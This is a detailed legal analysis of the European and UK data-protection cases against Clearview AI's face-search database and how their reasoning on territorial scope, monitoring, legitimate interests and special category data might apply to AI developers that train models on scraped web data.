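# The Clearview AI cases as precedent for regulating AI built on scraped personal data

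## What Clearview did and how the cases against it ran

Clearview AI, a US company incorporated in Delaware, copies photographs of faces from the public web and sells police and security bodies a tool to search them. A client uploads a picture of a person and receives other pictures that probably show the same face, with links to the source pages. Since 2021, data-protection regulators in six European countries have found that this breaks the law. Clearview has challenged the British decision as far as the Court of Appeal.

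The cases interest people well beyond facial recognition because developers of generative AI also rely on web scraping, the automated copying of content from web pages. They use very large datasets to train models that produce text, images or other content, and much of what they copy concerns real people. The law firm Ashfords, in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), called the first UK ruling on Clearview important for "how AI companies can use personal data for training models". That reading is generous, since the tribunal had decided only whether the UK regulator had any power over the company.

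The relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK GDPR, the nearly identical version that the UK kept after Brexit. Both govern personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including information that is already public. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how personal data are processed. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting to deleting. Stricter rules protect special category data, such as health data, political opinions and biometric data used to identify someone.

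### From web page to search result

The best account of the technology comes from the First-tier Tribunal, the UK body that hears appeals against the regulator. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces its findings of fact at length. The First-tier judges made these findings after hearing Clearview's general counsel, so the description is largely the company's own.

Clearview first gathers images using programs called crawlers or scrapers, which visit public web pages and copy the images on them, whether or not they show a face. Its own general crawler collects the most. Contractors supply more, some of them from scrapers built for a single website that hosts many pictures. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file named robots.txt. Clearview's own crawler skips sites that use the file to exclude search engines, but the contractors' single-site scrapers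 ignore such instructions. Neither collects images from password-protected pages. Technical obstacles have kept some large platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, out of the collection.

The scraper collects each image along with the web address of its source and any text beside it. If the image comes from a social media profile, the scraper also collects the profile's link, name and description. It also keeps any camera data left in the file. These data sometimes record where the photograph was taken, but websites usually remove them on upload. In January 2022, Clearview estimated from a search of 3 billion images that 2% carried location data.

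Software similar to a phone's face detector then separates images with faces from those without. Since 2022, Clearview has discarded the images without faces. Before that, it kept them but did not use them in the service.

Next, a machine-learning algorithm turns each face into a facial vector, a long list of numbers that work as coordinates, so similar faces have vectors that lie close together. The system stores neighbouring vectors near each other to make searches efficient. The parties called this clustering "indexing". Clearview keeps the vectors in one database, the web addresses and other text in a second, and the images with an outside cloud provider.

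To run a search, the client uploads a picture, which the tribunal calls a probe image. The system computes vectors for the face in it and compares them with the stored ones. The client then sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, each with a coloured circle, green for a very close likeness and amber for a weaker one. If no stored image is similar enough, the search returns nothing. The system never states who the person is. The client works that out by following the links, and may learn much more in the process. The sample results put before the tribunal revealed people's relationships, jobs and drinking habits, and whether they had been arrested. A client can also attach an alert to a probe image, which reports any matching picture that the scrapers copy later.

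In October 2022 the database held an estimated 20 billion images or more, and the tribunal heard an estimate that it was growing by 75 million a day, enough to double in about nine months. Clearview could not tell the UK regulator how many of the images showed UK residents. It can exclude some pictures by place, as it did for Illinois after a settlement there in May 2022, but only when there is a clue such as surviving location data, a local server or a web address containing "Chicago".

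Nobody disputed that the images and the text attached to them are personal data, or that Clearview is the controller of the database. Its clients have no say in what it scrapes. The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview and the client are joint controllers for the searches, because Clearview accepts only clients with law-enforcement or national-security purposes and the client chooses whose face to submit. The tribunal also treated the vectors as special category data. It listed Clearview's processing activities, from scraping through storage and indexing to delivering results, but did not include training the algorithm. Anyone applying the case to generative AI therefore has to argue that its reasoning extends to training.

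### The complaints of May 2021

Clearview was little known until the *New York Times* described its practices in January 2020. Regulators in Hamburg and Sweden then took isolated action. *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, by Privacy International, records that four campaign groups sought a more coordinated response on 27 May 2021. Privacy International, a UK charity, complained to the British and French regulators, noyb (the European Center for Digital Rights) to the Austrian one, Homo Digitalis to the Greek one, and the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights to the Italian one. The groups argued that Clearview had no legal ground for collecting people's pictures, let alone for extracting biometric data from them, and that putting a photograph online does not permit every later use of it.

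In the groups' joint statement, Ioannis Kouvakas, then a legal officer at Privacy International, said that European law is very clear about the purposes for which companies can use people's data. Extracting people's facial features, or passing them on to police forces and businesses, went "far beyond what we could ever expect as online users", he said. On this argument, a company may not use photographs for any purpose it likes just because anyone can see them. Kouvakas was speaking about facial recognition, and the statement contains nothing about training AI models. His colleague Lucie Audibert came closer to a general objection to scraping when she accused Clearview of treating the internet as a place "where everything is up for grabs".

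Clearview replied that it had never had a contract with an EU customer, according to *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But it offered trials of its service to a small number of UK clients between June 2019 and March 2020, starting while the UK was still in the EU. Those clients ran 721 searches. At least five UK law-enforcement organisations took part, according to the *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator.

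### Six regulators, six decisions

All five regulators that received the complaints found against Clearview. The Dutch regulator, which was not among them, reached the same result in 2024.

| Country | Date | Penalty | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | December 2021 (order); October 2022 and May 2023 (penalties) | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop the processing and delete the data within two months |
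| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Erase data on people in Italy; name a representative in the EU |
| UK | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Delete UK residents' data and stop processing it |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting data on people in Greece and delete what it holds |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Finding of illegality, without a general ban |
| Netherlands | 3 September 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations |

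Clearview faced separate decisions across the EU because it has no office there, so each national regulator could act for its own territory. A company with its main European office in, say, Ireland deals chiefly with the Irish regulator, which leads for the whole EU. The lack of an office is also why the Italian regulator ordered Clearview to appoint a representative, an order reported in *Facial recognition*, a notice on the website of the EDPB, the board of EU regulators. The regulators agreed more about the illegality of Clearview's conduct than about the remedy. Austria imposed no fine, while the Greek regulator fined Clearview €20 million for the same conduct and banned further collection, as the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* reports.

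### The British case

The Commissioner brought the UK enforcement action, though accounts sometimes credit the litigation to Privacy International. The Commissioner had begun asking questions before the charity complained. The penalty notice cites a reply from Clearview dated 21 July 2020, ten months before the complaint. In November 2021 the Commissioner announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million. The final notices, dated 18 May 2022, reduced the fine to £7,552,800 and ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data.

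Clearview appealed on 29 June 2022. It denied the breaches and argued that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction over a foreign company with its kind of clients. The First-tier Tribunal considered jurisdiction first, as a preliminary issue, heard three days of argument in November 2022, and ruled for Clearview on 17 October 2023. The judges accepted that Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of people in the UK, but held that work for foreign police and security bodies fell outside the law's subject matter.

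The Commissioner sought permission to appeal a month later and obtained it in January 2025. Privacy International then applied to intervene, which would let it make submissions without being a party. Judge Church allowed this on 16 May 2025, reasoning that the charity's expertise on territorial jurisdiction would complement the regulator's. The charity could file 25 pages of submissions and speak for half an hour at the hearing, later extended to 40 minutes.

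A three-judge panel of the Upper Tribunal heard the appeal in June 2025 and reversed the result in a decision dated 6 October 2025. It held that the GDPR and UK GDPR apply to Clearview's processing and that the nature of its clients does not put it outside their scope. The panel sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal for a hearing on the alleged breaches. On 19 December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

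The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three grounds, all about whether the law applies to Clearview. At the hearing, the company maintained that its technology does not monitor behaviour, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). No judgment had appeared by early December 2026.

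### Who has to follow these decisions

Lawyers use "precedent" in a strict sense and a loose one, and people cite Clearview in both. Strictly, a precedent is a ruling on a point of law that a lower court in the same system must follow. The Upper Tribunal's reading of the GDPR therefore binds the First-tier Tribunal, which must apply it to any other foreign company that contests the Commissioner's power on similar facts. A Court of Appeal judgment would bind both tribunals and could replace that reading.

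No court or regulator in the EU has to follow either of them. But the Upper Tribunal interpreted the EU's own GDPR, because some of Clearview's processing took place while it still applied in the UK, and EU judges may find its reasoning helpful. The Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the GDPR means in the EU.

Regulators' decisions are precedents only in the loose sense. Each binds the company it addresses, subject to appeal, and can only persuade elsewhere. They sometimes do persuade, and the Commissioner pointed out in the penalty notice that the French regulator had already taken a similar view of jurisdiction over Clearview. Privacy International filed the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions with its written argument to the Upper Tribunal, but the judges placed no reliance on them because an appeal on law was no place for new factual material. That reason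 was procedural, so the refusal doesn't imply that the judges disagreed with the three regulators.

The British rulings also leave open whether Clearview's scraping was unlawful, although some statements about them suggest otherwise. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, welcomed the October 2025 decision as upholding his office's ability to protect people from having their images "unlawfully scraped". Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* is more careful, and says that the First-tier Tribunal still has to consider whether Clearview broke the rules. The only European findings listed above that it did are those of the six regulators, and the British one is still under appeal. If Clearview wins in the Court of Appeal, the Commissioner's notices will probably cease to have effect, and no UK tribunal will rule on whether the scraping was lawful unless the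 Supreme Court takes up the case.

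## When data-protection law reaches an AI developer abroad

The Court of Appeal is now considering whether British data-protection law applies to Clearview. The answer depends mainly on Article 3 of the GDPR, which sets the law's territorial scope, meaning when it binds a company outside the EU or, in the British version, outside the UK. The same article determines whether an AI developer abroad must comply when it trains a model on data about people in the EU or the UK.

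### The routes in Article 3

Data-protection law most easily reaches a foreign developer that has an establishment in the territory, such as a branch or subsidiary. Article 3(1) covers processing "in the context of the activities" of that establishment, wherever the computers are. EU law applied to Google in a case about its search results because Google had an establishment in France. Clearview has no office in the UK or the EU, so regulators had to rely on Article 3(2), which covers companies without a local presence.

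Article 3(2)(a) applies when a company offers goods or services to people in the territory, even free of charge. Having a website that people there can open is not enough. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, the test is whether the company appears to intend to serve those people, as shown by signs such as prices in the local currency or references to local customers. Article 3(2)(b) concerns the monitoring of people's behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the territory. In both cases the company's processing need only be "related to" the offer or the monitoring, and much of the Clearview litigation is about what "related to" means.

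The EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, which the Upper Tribunal quotes at length, require "targeting" of people in the EU, either through an offer or through monitoring, in addition to handling their data. They apply this test to each activity rather than to the company as a whole, so a developer may have to follow the GDPR when it runs a chatbot but not in some of its other work. The guidelines do not bind British courts, though the Court of Appeal has treated them as relevant.

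### The monitoring test in the First-tier Tribunal

The First-tier Tribunal divided the monitoring route into four elements:

1. There is processing of personal data.
2. The data concern people in the UK.
3. The controller or processor has no establishment in the UK.
4. The processing relates to the monitoring of those people's behaviour in the UK.

Clearview accepted that it processed personal data and had no UK establishment. The Commissioner did not have to identify a particular person in the UK whose data Clearview had processed. The judges thought it inevitable that a database of billions of faces included people in the UK, and that every search compared their facial vectors with the picture the client submitted.

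The remaining question was whether there had been monitoring, which the law does not define. The tribunal suggested that a description of behaviour will contain a verb. A person's height or age is not behaviour, but where they are, what they write and whom they associate with are. A single search could amount to monitoring, although just putting a name to a face could not. On this view, Clearview's clients monitored people because they used the results to find suspects and predict their behaviour. The tribunal thought foreign police were less likely to find someone in Britain, but still found it more likely than not that some monitoring of behaviour in the UK took place.

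The tribunal did not accept that Clearview itself monitored anyone. The Commissioner had compared the gathering and indexing of facial vectors to state surveillance, an argument that became known as the "indexing case". The tribunal rejected this argument because the vectors contain no information about behaviour and grouping them is "an automated, mathematical exercise". A foreign AI developer could say much the same about training a model, so the Upper Tribunal's treatment of this point matters well beyond face search.

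### Why the Upper Tribunal found that Clearview monitors people

The Upper Tribunal thought the lower judges had considered only the vectors and the indexing, when they should have looked at everything Clearview gathers and stores about a person. For example, the company held pictures of one man performing music at a particular time and place and carrying a handgun in his belt or pocket. These were stored and searchable whether or not any client ever looked for him.

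Clearview replied that monitoring requires somebody to watch, and that nobody at the company can see the data. Jamie Susskind, a barrister for the Commissioner, answered with the example of a hotel that keeps a camera running in its lobby. The tribunal agreed that the hotel is monitoring its guests even if no one plays the recording, because the hotel makes it so that someone can check it if needed.

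Clearview also pointed out that it sorts pictures by facial similarity, not by what people are doing. The judges called this argument misconceived. Anyone who wants to monitor people will file information about them by identity, and the ability to pick out individuals made Clearview's service so well suited to monitoring.

This broad definition of monitoring includes the passive, automated collection, sorting, classification and storage of data "with a view to potential subsequent use" of profiling techniques by the same company or another controller. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates something personal about an individual, such as their reliability, interests or movements. Monitoring does not require human involvement or any analysis beyond automated sorting and classification.

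But the judges accepted, following *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), that gathering data probably does not amount to monitoring on its own. In that case, a man living in the UK sued a US news website and its journalists. Lord Justice Warby said that creating a collection of data about the claimant's behaviour might not be monitoring, but that assembling, analysing and sorting it for publication arguably was. His remarks are tentative because the Court of Appeal only had to decide whether the claim had a real prospect of success. The EDPB's guidelines similarly do not treat all online collection or analysis as monitoring, and they consider the controller's purpose and any later profiling. Clearview's activity counted as monitoring because it sorted the data it gathered and did so for clients who wanted to search for people.

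### Monitoring by somebody else

The Upper Tribunal also held, as an alternative basis for its decision, that Article 3(2)(b) applies even if Clearview itself monitors nobody, because its processing is related to monitoring by its clients. The article refers to "the monitoring" of behaviour without specifying who does it, so the judges read it as covering a controller whose processing relates to another controller's monitoring.

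The judges found some support in an example from the EDPB's guidelines, in which a US cloud provider stores data for a US health app with users in the EU. The provider comes under the GDPR because of the app company's monitoring. However, the cloud provider acts on the app company's instructions, while Clearview runs its own database for its own business. The judges acknowledged that the facts differed but thought the example still showed that one company's monitoring can bring another under the GDPR.

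Clearview's processing was very closely connected to its clients' monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal had found that the company collected and organised the data only for its clients' use, and that the clients could not do their monitoring without the database. The Upper Tribunal did not require a connection this close. It rejected Clearview's submission that the law demands "the strongest possible connection", and it found no minimum amount of monitoring in the UK below which the law would not apply. A very small amount may affect the penalty but does not remove the regulator's power.

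### Clearview's case for a narrower law

Anya Proops KC led Clearview's case and, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026), also acts for it in the current appeal. She began with comity, the respect that states owe to one another's sovereignty. English courts presume that Parliament does not intend to govern foreigners abroad, because doing so offends other states and usually achieves little. In a 2021 case, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel a US company with no British presence to produce documents held overseas. Proops argued that courts should show similar restraint when a law clearly applies abroad and the dispute is over how far it reaches. Because the GDPR allows large fines and orders that can close a business, she argued, courts should prefer the narrowest reading its words allow.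 She conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the ordinary meaning of the words decided the matter.

The Upper Tribunal answered that Article 3(2) expressly applies to foreign companies, so courts need not read it as narrowly as possible. This addresses the presumption that legislation does not apply abroad. It is a less complete answer to the question of how far the article extends, since a legislature can intend to cover some foreign companies without intending to cover everyone who supplies them.

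Proops argued for Clearview that the law should regulate those who do the monitoring, not their suppliers, because the monitoring is where the intrusion occurs. She relied on two European Commission documents, from 2012 and 2016, which describe the law as applying to foreign companies that offer goods or services or monitor people. Neither mentions companies that help others to monitor. She also argued that the words "related to" would still serve a purpose on this reading, because they would cover the monitoring company's preparatory work but not its unrelated activities. The judges gave the documents little weight because they were brief, high-level descriptions. The judges also found her reading of "related to" unnatural, and thought that legislators who wanted a narrow rule could have omitted the words.

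The foreseeability argument may trouble AI developers most. EU law is supposed to be clear enough for people to foresee its effects. Clearview argued that a supplier often cannot know what its customers do with its product, so it cannot tell whether the law applies to it. The tribunal was unpersuaded because Clearview's own sales materials presented the service as a way to learn about individuals as well as identify them. The company therefore knew the general use, even if it did not know the particular case. This reasoning depends on Clearview's facts, and the seller of a general-purpose model could make the same objection on stronger facts.

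### Why serving foreign police did not help

Clearview had won in the First-tier Tribunal on material scope, meaning which activities the GDPR covers. Article 2(2)(a) excludes "an activity which falls outside the scope of Union law", and the tribunal applied this to work for foreign police and security bodies. Clearview defended the result by arguing that its search and the client's investigation merge when the client uploads a picture, so regulating the company means indirectly regulating a foreign government. The Upper Tribunal instead adopted Privacy International's reading, that the exclusion refers to matters EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. International law puts foreign states beyond the regulator's reach, and that immunity can extend to their agents or to private bodies exercising sovereign authority, but Clearview did not claim to be either. The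 judges treated it as a private company selling a service, whose searches remained separate from the client's work. An AI developer that sells to foreign governments on ordinary commercial terms would have the same difficulty relying on the exclusion.

### From face search to model training

Some lawyers think the ruling's definition of monitoring extends to AI training. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote that other AI development that scrapes data about people in the UK or EU "may well now be held to amount to monitoring", which it thinks could bring companies across the AI supply chain under the law. RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) lists model training among the activities that may bring a company under the law. The firm tells companies that "collect, classify, embed or profile public data at scale" to expect regulators to regard this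 as monitoring. Both firms are warning clients, and neither explains how training would meet the tribunal's definition. Ashfords is more reserved, calling Clearview's activities "relatively niche" and the wider significance of the case unsettled. The ICO describes the ruling as covering companies that "wish to monitor the behaviour of UK residents", and few AI developers would describe themselves that way.

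A large collection of web text certainly contains behaviour in the tribunal's sense, since people's posts record what they said, where they went and whom they met. It is less clear whether a developer who collects the text is monitoring those people. Developers do not usually organise the text by person, and they collect it to teach a model general patterns, not to evaluate the people mentioned in it.

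Developers get only limited help from the fact that a text corpus is not arranged by person. A recording from a hotel lobby is not arranged that way either, yet the Upper Tribunal had no doubt that the hotel was monitoring its guests. A regulator could add that anyone with access to the corpus can search it for a name.

A developer's better defence is its purpose. The tribunal's definition requires acting with a view to possibly profiling people later. The hotel keeps its recording so that somebody can check what a guest did, and Clearview keeps its database so that clients can look people up. A developer who uses a corpus only for training has no comparable plan, so merely training on scraped text probably falls outside Article 3(2)(b). That would change if the developer collected the data to build a product that reports on individuals.

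### Three developers

Suppose three companies, all without a UK office, scrape data that include people in Britain.

An AI developer abroad that runs a face-search service like Clearview's comes under data-protection law on both of the Upper Tribunal's grounds. Switching its clients from police forces to private detectives would not exempt it.

The second is a lab whose chatbot is open to UK users, with a price in pounds. The law probably covers it without any need to show monitoring, because it offers a service to people in the UK. The Italian regulator's proceedings against OpenAI and DeepSeek likewise concerned chatbots that people in Italy could use. Running the chatbot and handling users' conversations are clearly related to that offer. The link to training is less certain, because most people in the scraped data may never have used the product. In *Soriano*, the Court of Appeal proceeded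 on a basis that helps the regulator: the people whose data a company processes need not be the people to whom it offers the service, as long as the two activities are related. But Lord Justice Warby noted that the words could also require them to be the same people, and the court did not rule out that reading because nobody had argued for it. If they can be different people, training is hard to separate from the offer, since the lab trains the model to provide the service.

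The third lab only scrapes data and trains a model. It has no UK users, but it sells access to the model to companies elsewhere, some of which profile people. For example, a US recruitment agency might use it to summarise the social media posts of job applicants, including some who live in Leeds. The agency is arguably monitoring those applicants, but the lab probably is not, for the reasons above. The regulator would therefore have to show that the lab's training is related to the agency's monitoring.

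The Upper Tribunal's wording could cover the lab. The agency's use of the model depends on the lab having trained it, and the judges set no minimum amount of monitoring and no strict standard for how closely a developer's work must be connected to it. But the facts differ greatly from Clearview's. The agency supplies the posts itself, whereas Clearview's clients receive pictures from the company's own database. The lab also trained its model for thousands of uses and may not know about this one. A court would probably want a closer link, such as the lab advertising the model for background checks, or the model answering questions about applicants from what it learned in training.

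### What the Court of Appeal could change

Rijo, citing Privacy International's written argument, reports that Clearview has three grounds of appeal. First, Clearview challenges the finding that it monitors people itself. Second, it disputes that its processing relates to its clients' monitoring. Third, it argues that the processing falls outside the law because it forms part of a service to foreign states. Privacy International says the third ground matters only if Clearview wins on the first and loses on the second. If Clearview does its own monitoring, it cannot rely on any immunity its clients have, and Privacy International says Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities.

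The possible results would affect the three developers as follows.

| Court of Appeal's conclusion | Face-search firm | Lab with UK chatbot users | Lab that only scrapes and trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview monitors people itself | Within the law | Probably within, through its offer | Depends on how far the court makes purpose part of the test |
| Only its clients monitor, but its processing is related and foreign-state work is no defence | Within the law | Probably within, through its offer | Possibly within, through customers who profile people in the UK |
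| Only its clients monitor, and foreign-state work is exempt | Outside for state clients, possibly within for private ones | Probably within, through its offer | Possibly within, through its private customers |
| Clearview does not monitor, and its clients' monitoring does not count | Outside, unless it has UK customers | Probably within, through its offer | Outside |

The chatbot lab's position hardly changes, because it makes the offer itself and does not depend on anyone else's conduct. A win on ground 3 alone would be of limited use even to Clearview, because some of its clients are private contractors and the Upper Tribunal found too little evidence that they were exercising sovereign authority.

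A ruling only that Clearview itself monitors people would be the least informative result for a lab that only scrapes and trains. The appeal would then fail, and the judges could leave ground 2 undecided. The Upper Tribunal's wide reading of "related to" would still bind the First-tier Tribunal, but no higher court would have ruled on how closely a supplier must be connected to its customer's monitoring.

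## Whether scraping personal data to train a model can be lawful

A developer subject to the GDPR may scrape personal data if it has a legal ground and meets the law's other conditions. Regulators found that Clearview had no legal ground and broke several other rules. Any company that copies the web on a large scale would find some of these breaches hard to avoid. Others come from turning faces into a search tool.

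### The breaches regulators found

The GDPR lists six lawful bases for processing, among them consent, a contract with the person and legitimate interests. In the UK penalty notice of 2022, the Commissioner found that Clearview had none of them. Clearview had not told people in the UK that it held their pictures, and had no process to stop it keeping the data indefinitely. It processed biometric data without meeting any of the exceptions the law requires for special category data. People who asked whether they were in the database had to send Clearview a photograph, which the Commissioner thought might discourage them from asking.

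The French regulator, the CNIL, found that legitimate interests could not justify the database. It considered the collection exceptionally large and intrusive, and said that people who put a photograph online do not expect a company to use it to build a face-search system for police. It also found that Clearview obstructed requests from the people pictured. The company gave them access only to data collected in the previous 12 months, allowed them two requests a year, and answered some people only after they had written many times.

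Like Clearview, an AI lab has difficulty getting consent and giving notice because it has no relationship with most of the people whose data it copies. It usually has to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, as Clearview would have had to.

### One test, two collections

Article 6(1)(f) allows processing without consent on the basis of legitimate interests if the controller passes a three-part test, which the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out for AI developers. First, the company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, the processing must be necessary, meaning that it serves the interest and that no equally effective method would intrude less. Third, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This third part, called the balancing test, takes account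 of what people would reasonably expect.

| Part of the test | Clearview's database | A web-scraped training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Selling face searches to police and security bodies | Building a model, such as one that powers a chatbot |
| Necessity | The service needs identifiable faces, and more of them make it more useful | Some personal data may be needed, but licensed, synthetic or filtered data may replace part of it |
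| Balance: expectations | People posted pictures for friends, employers or the public, not for a police search tool | Some people now know that developers scrape the web, but many posts predate generative AI |
| Balance: consequences | A stranger can find a person's other pictures and, through the links, their name and history | The model may repeat personal details or help someone make a deepfake, but most people are never singled out |
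| Balance: safeguards | Removing what identifies people would end the service | The developer can remove names, faces and whole websites before training |

An AI developer's main advantage over Clearview is that its model may not need recognizable faces, which Clearview's product depends on. The academic curators of DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned web images, trained models with and without blurred faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models performed similarly on the curators' tests. This finding also makes it harder for a developer to justify leaving faces unblurred, because it suggests that the model does not need them.

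The way a developer collects data also affects whether its scraping is lawful. The EDPB says that people cannot reasonably expect scraping from a platform that forbids it in its terms and blocks crawlers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests. A lab that ignores robots.txt, as Clearview's contractors did, therefore has a weaker case for lawfulness, even if its model is harmless.

### Privacy International's comparison

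In January 2024, the Commissioner opened a consultation on generative AI with the provisional view that legitimate interests could support training on scraped data. Privacy International argued in its March response that Clearview's scraping was "no different" in kind from scraping for generative AI. In both cases, a company copies what people posted for other reasons and does not tell them, which the Commissioner calls invisible processing. People who do not know that a company has their data cannot object or ask the company to delete it. Privacy International also warned that a permissive rule for AI would again allow firms like Clearview to operate, because they could defend their collections on the same grounds.

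The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of data, took the opposite view of scraping in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Lawful Basis for Web Scraping* (2024), which does not discuss Clearview. It argued that the regulator allows search companies to copy the web without knowing what people will look for, so the general purpose of building a model should also be a valid interest, even if the developer cannot foresee the model's uses. The think tank also argued that people who put data online should expect some processing, and that the data's availability "should automatically satisfy the balancing test".

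One supporting claim in the submission to the Commissioner, that users cannot reach training data through a finished model, is wrong. Hong and colleagues cite research that extracted personal information from ChatGPT and near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen. The submission omits a better argument for developers, which is that training does not aim to identify anyone. Clearview computes a vector from a face to find that person again, while a lab uses a photograph to teach a model what faces or bicycles generally look like.

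Privacy International is right that the collection is comparable. Whether Clearview or a model developer scrapes a person's holiday picture, that person gets no notice and loses the same control over it. The comparison is weaker for the rest of the test, because balancing also considers what the company does with the picture afterwards. But the warning about allowing scraping like Clearview's again is a good answer to the think tank's proposed rule. If public availability settled the balancing test by itself, Clearview would pass too, because it also does not copy password-protected pages.

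### The Commissioner's answer

The ICO published its response in December 2024, after 77 organisations and 16 members of the public had replied to its consultation. *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* kept legitimate interests as the only realistic basis. The ICO considered consent unworkable because the developer does not know the people whose data it scrapes, and because the model might need retraining if someone withdrew consent.

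In the first paper, the Commissioner assumed that most generative AI training needs scraped data. Publishers and artists pointed out that developers can license material instead. The Commissioner is now stricter about necessity, and developers must explain why they cannot use another source. The Commissioner also refused to treat innovation as a benefit in itself, and said that the responses contained too little verifiable evidence to judge whether the proposed technical safeguards work.

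In discussing the balancing test, the ICO described the harm in terms close to Privacy International's. It called scraping for AI a high-risk, invisible activity and said developers are likely to struggle with the test if poor transparency leaves people unable to use their rights. It added that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to inform people. But it did not conclude that the scraping must be unlawful, so a developer with better evidence and better notices might still be able to scrape lawfully.

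The response also notes that whether a creative work is personal data depends partly on the tools available for identifying someone in it, such as facial-recognition search engines. A service like Clearview's can therefore bring a portrait of an unnamed person in somebody else's training set under data-protection law.

The UK position may change. The government has consulted on data regulation in the age of AI, and CIPL, a data-policy think tank, replied in September 2026.

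### What EU regulators now expect

The EU's regulators first addressed the question in May 2024, in an interim report by the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce, which coordinated national investigations of OpenAI. The taskforce considered the collection of training data separately from the chatbot's later use. It did not decide whether OpenAI's scraping was lawful, but suggested that safeguards could shift the balance of interests in a developer's favour, such as excluding public social media profiles and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. In December 2024, the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 confirmed that legitimate interests could in principle be a legal basis for AI development.

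The guidelines of July 2026 are more concrete but still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 30 October, according to the EDPB. In one example, a company that scrapes voice recordings to build a voice generator, without protecting the data or limiting misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, a company building a text model generally can rely on them if it uses only freely accessible material that the people concerned have clearly made public themselves. It must also leave out copyright works whose owners object, limit the model's tendency to repeat its training data, publish its sources and help people use their rights.

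The second example describes an unusually careful developer. Much of the information about a person on the web comes from someone else, such as a newspaper or a former employer, and a crawler cannot easily distinguish it from what the person posted themselves. The example shows that lawful scraping is possible, but it offers little support to a lab that has already copied most of the public web.

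The guidelines are more flexible on notice. A developer that scrapes two decades of forum posts and has no contact details may publish a notice on its website instead of writing to everyone. If it scrapes a closed group of 5,000 people and has their email addresses, it must tell them individually. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law blog Privacy World, credits the EDPB with admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and cannot easily remove what a model has learned, but objects that the draft guidelines do not always adjust their demands to those limits.

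The Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany considered a similar question in May 2025. It refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In summary proceedings, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. Unlike most companies that scrape other people's websites, Meta was using data from its own platforms and had told its users in advance.

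### Special category data, tested on a real dataset

A developer that passes the legitimate-interests test must still comply with Article 9, which forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies. Clearview and a training corpus differ most clearly here, but the difference does not always favour the developer.

Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face is special category biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow or confirm unique identification. Clearview does this to every face it keeps, but a lab that trains an image generator normally does not. Hong and colleagues therefore go too far, by the GDPR's definition, when they call each unblurred face in CommonPool biometric data. But training data contain other special category data, such as captions that mention someone's religion or health.

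To see what such a dataset contains, the researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool (about 12.8 million samples) in April 2025, using the default settings. They extracted text from the images with software, flagged possible personal information with a detection tool and keyword searches, and checked the flagged samples by hand.

A keyword search of part of the dataset found 142 samples that linked a full name to a sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and 139 of them showed a face. At that rate, about one in 90,000, the full dataset would contain roughly 142,000 such samples. The true number is probably higher because the search used only English keywords. Some of the samples describe celebrities or religious leaders, but one shows a high-school student who had given an interview about attending a queer event and probably did not expect the picture to be used to train a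 model.

The estimate for CVs was larger. The researchers matched 168 CVs to real people with a public presence online, which implies at least 136,000 such CVs in the whole dataset. Some CVs gave the person's disability, religion or ethnicity.

The blurring was also incomplete. The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images, and it found faces in 1,445 where the curators' own detector had found none. They checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854. They estimate that between 100 and 119 million images in the full dataset show faces that the default settings do not blur, although most of these faces are very small.

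In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive ("special category") data applies to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so the operator need not check every page in advance. The EDPB thinks this reasoning may also apply to AI training if the developer collects such data only incidentally and works to keep them out. It expects developers to filter the data before collection, delete any special category data they still collect, and control what the finished model can reveal.

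Clearview could not use this route, since it creates biometric data on purpose. A developer using CommonPool as published would also struggle to use it, because the curators filtered for sexual or toxic content and for faces, but not for captions about religion or health. Better filters would help, but MCTD, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, told the Commissioner that it doubted whether scrapers can tell special category data from ordinary personal data. The ICO has not offered developers a similar concession. It says that Article 9 still applies when a developer processes such data unintentionally, except where someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data but the developer does not intend to infer it.

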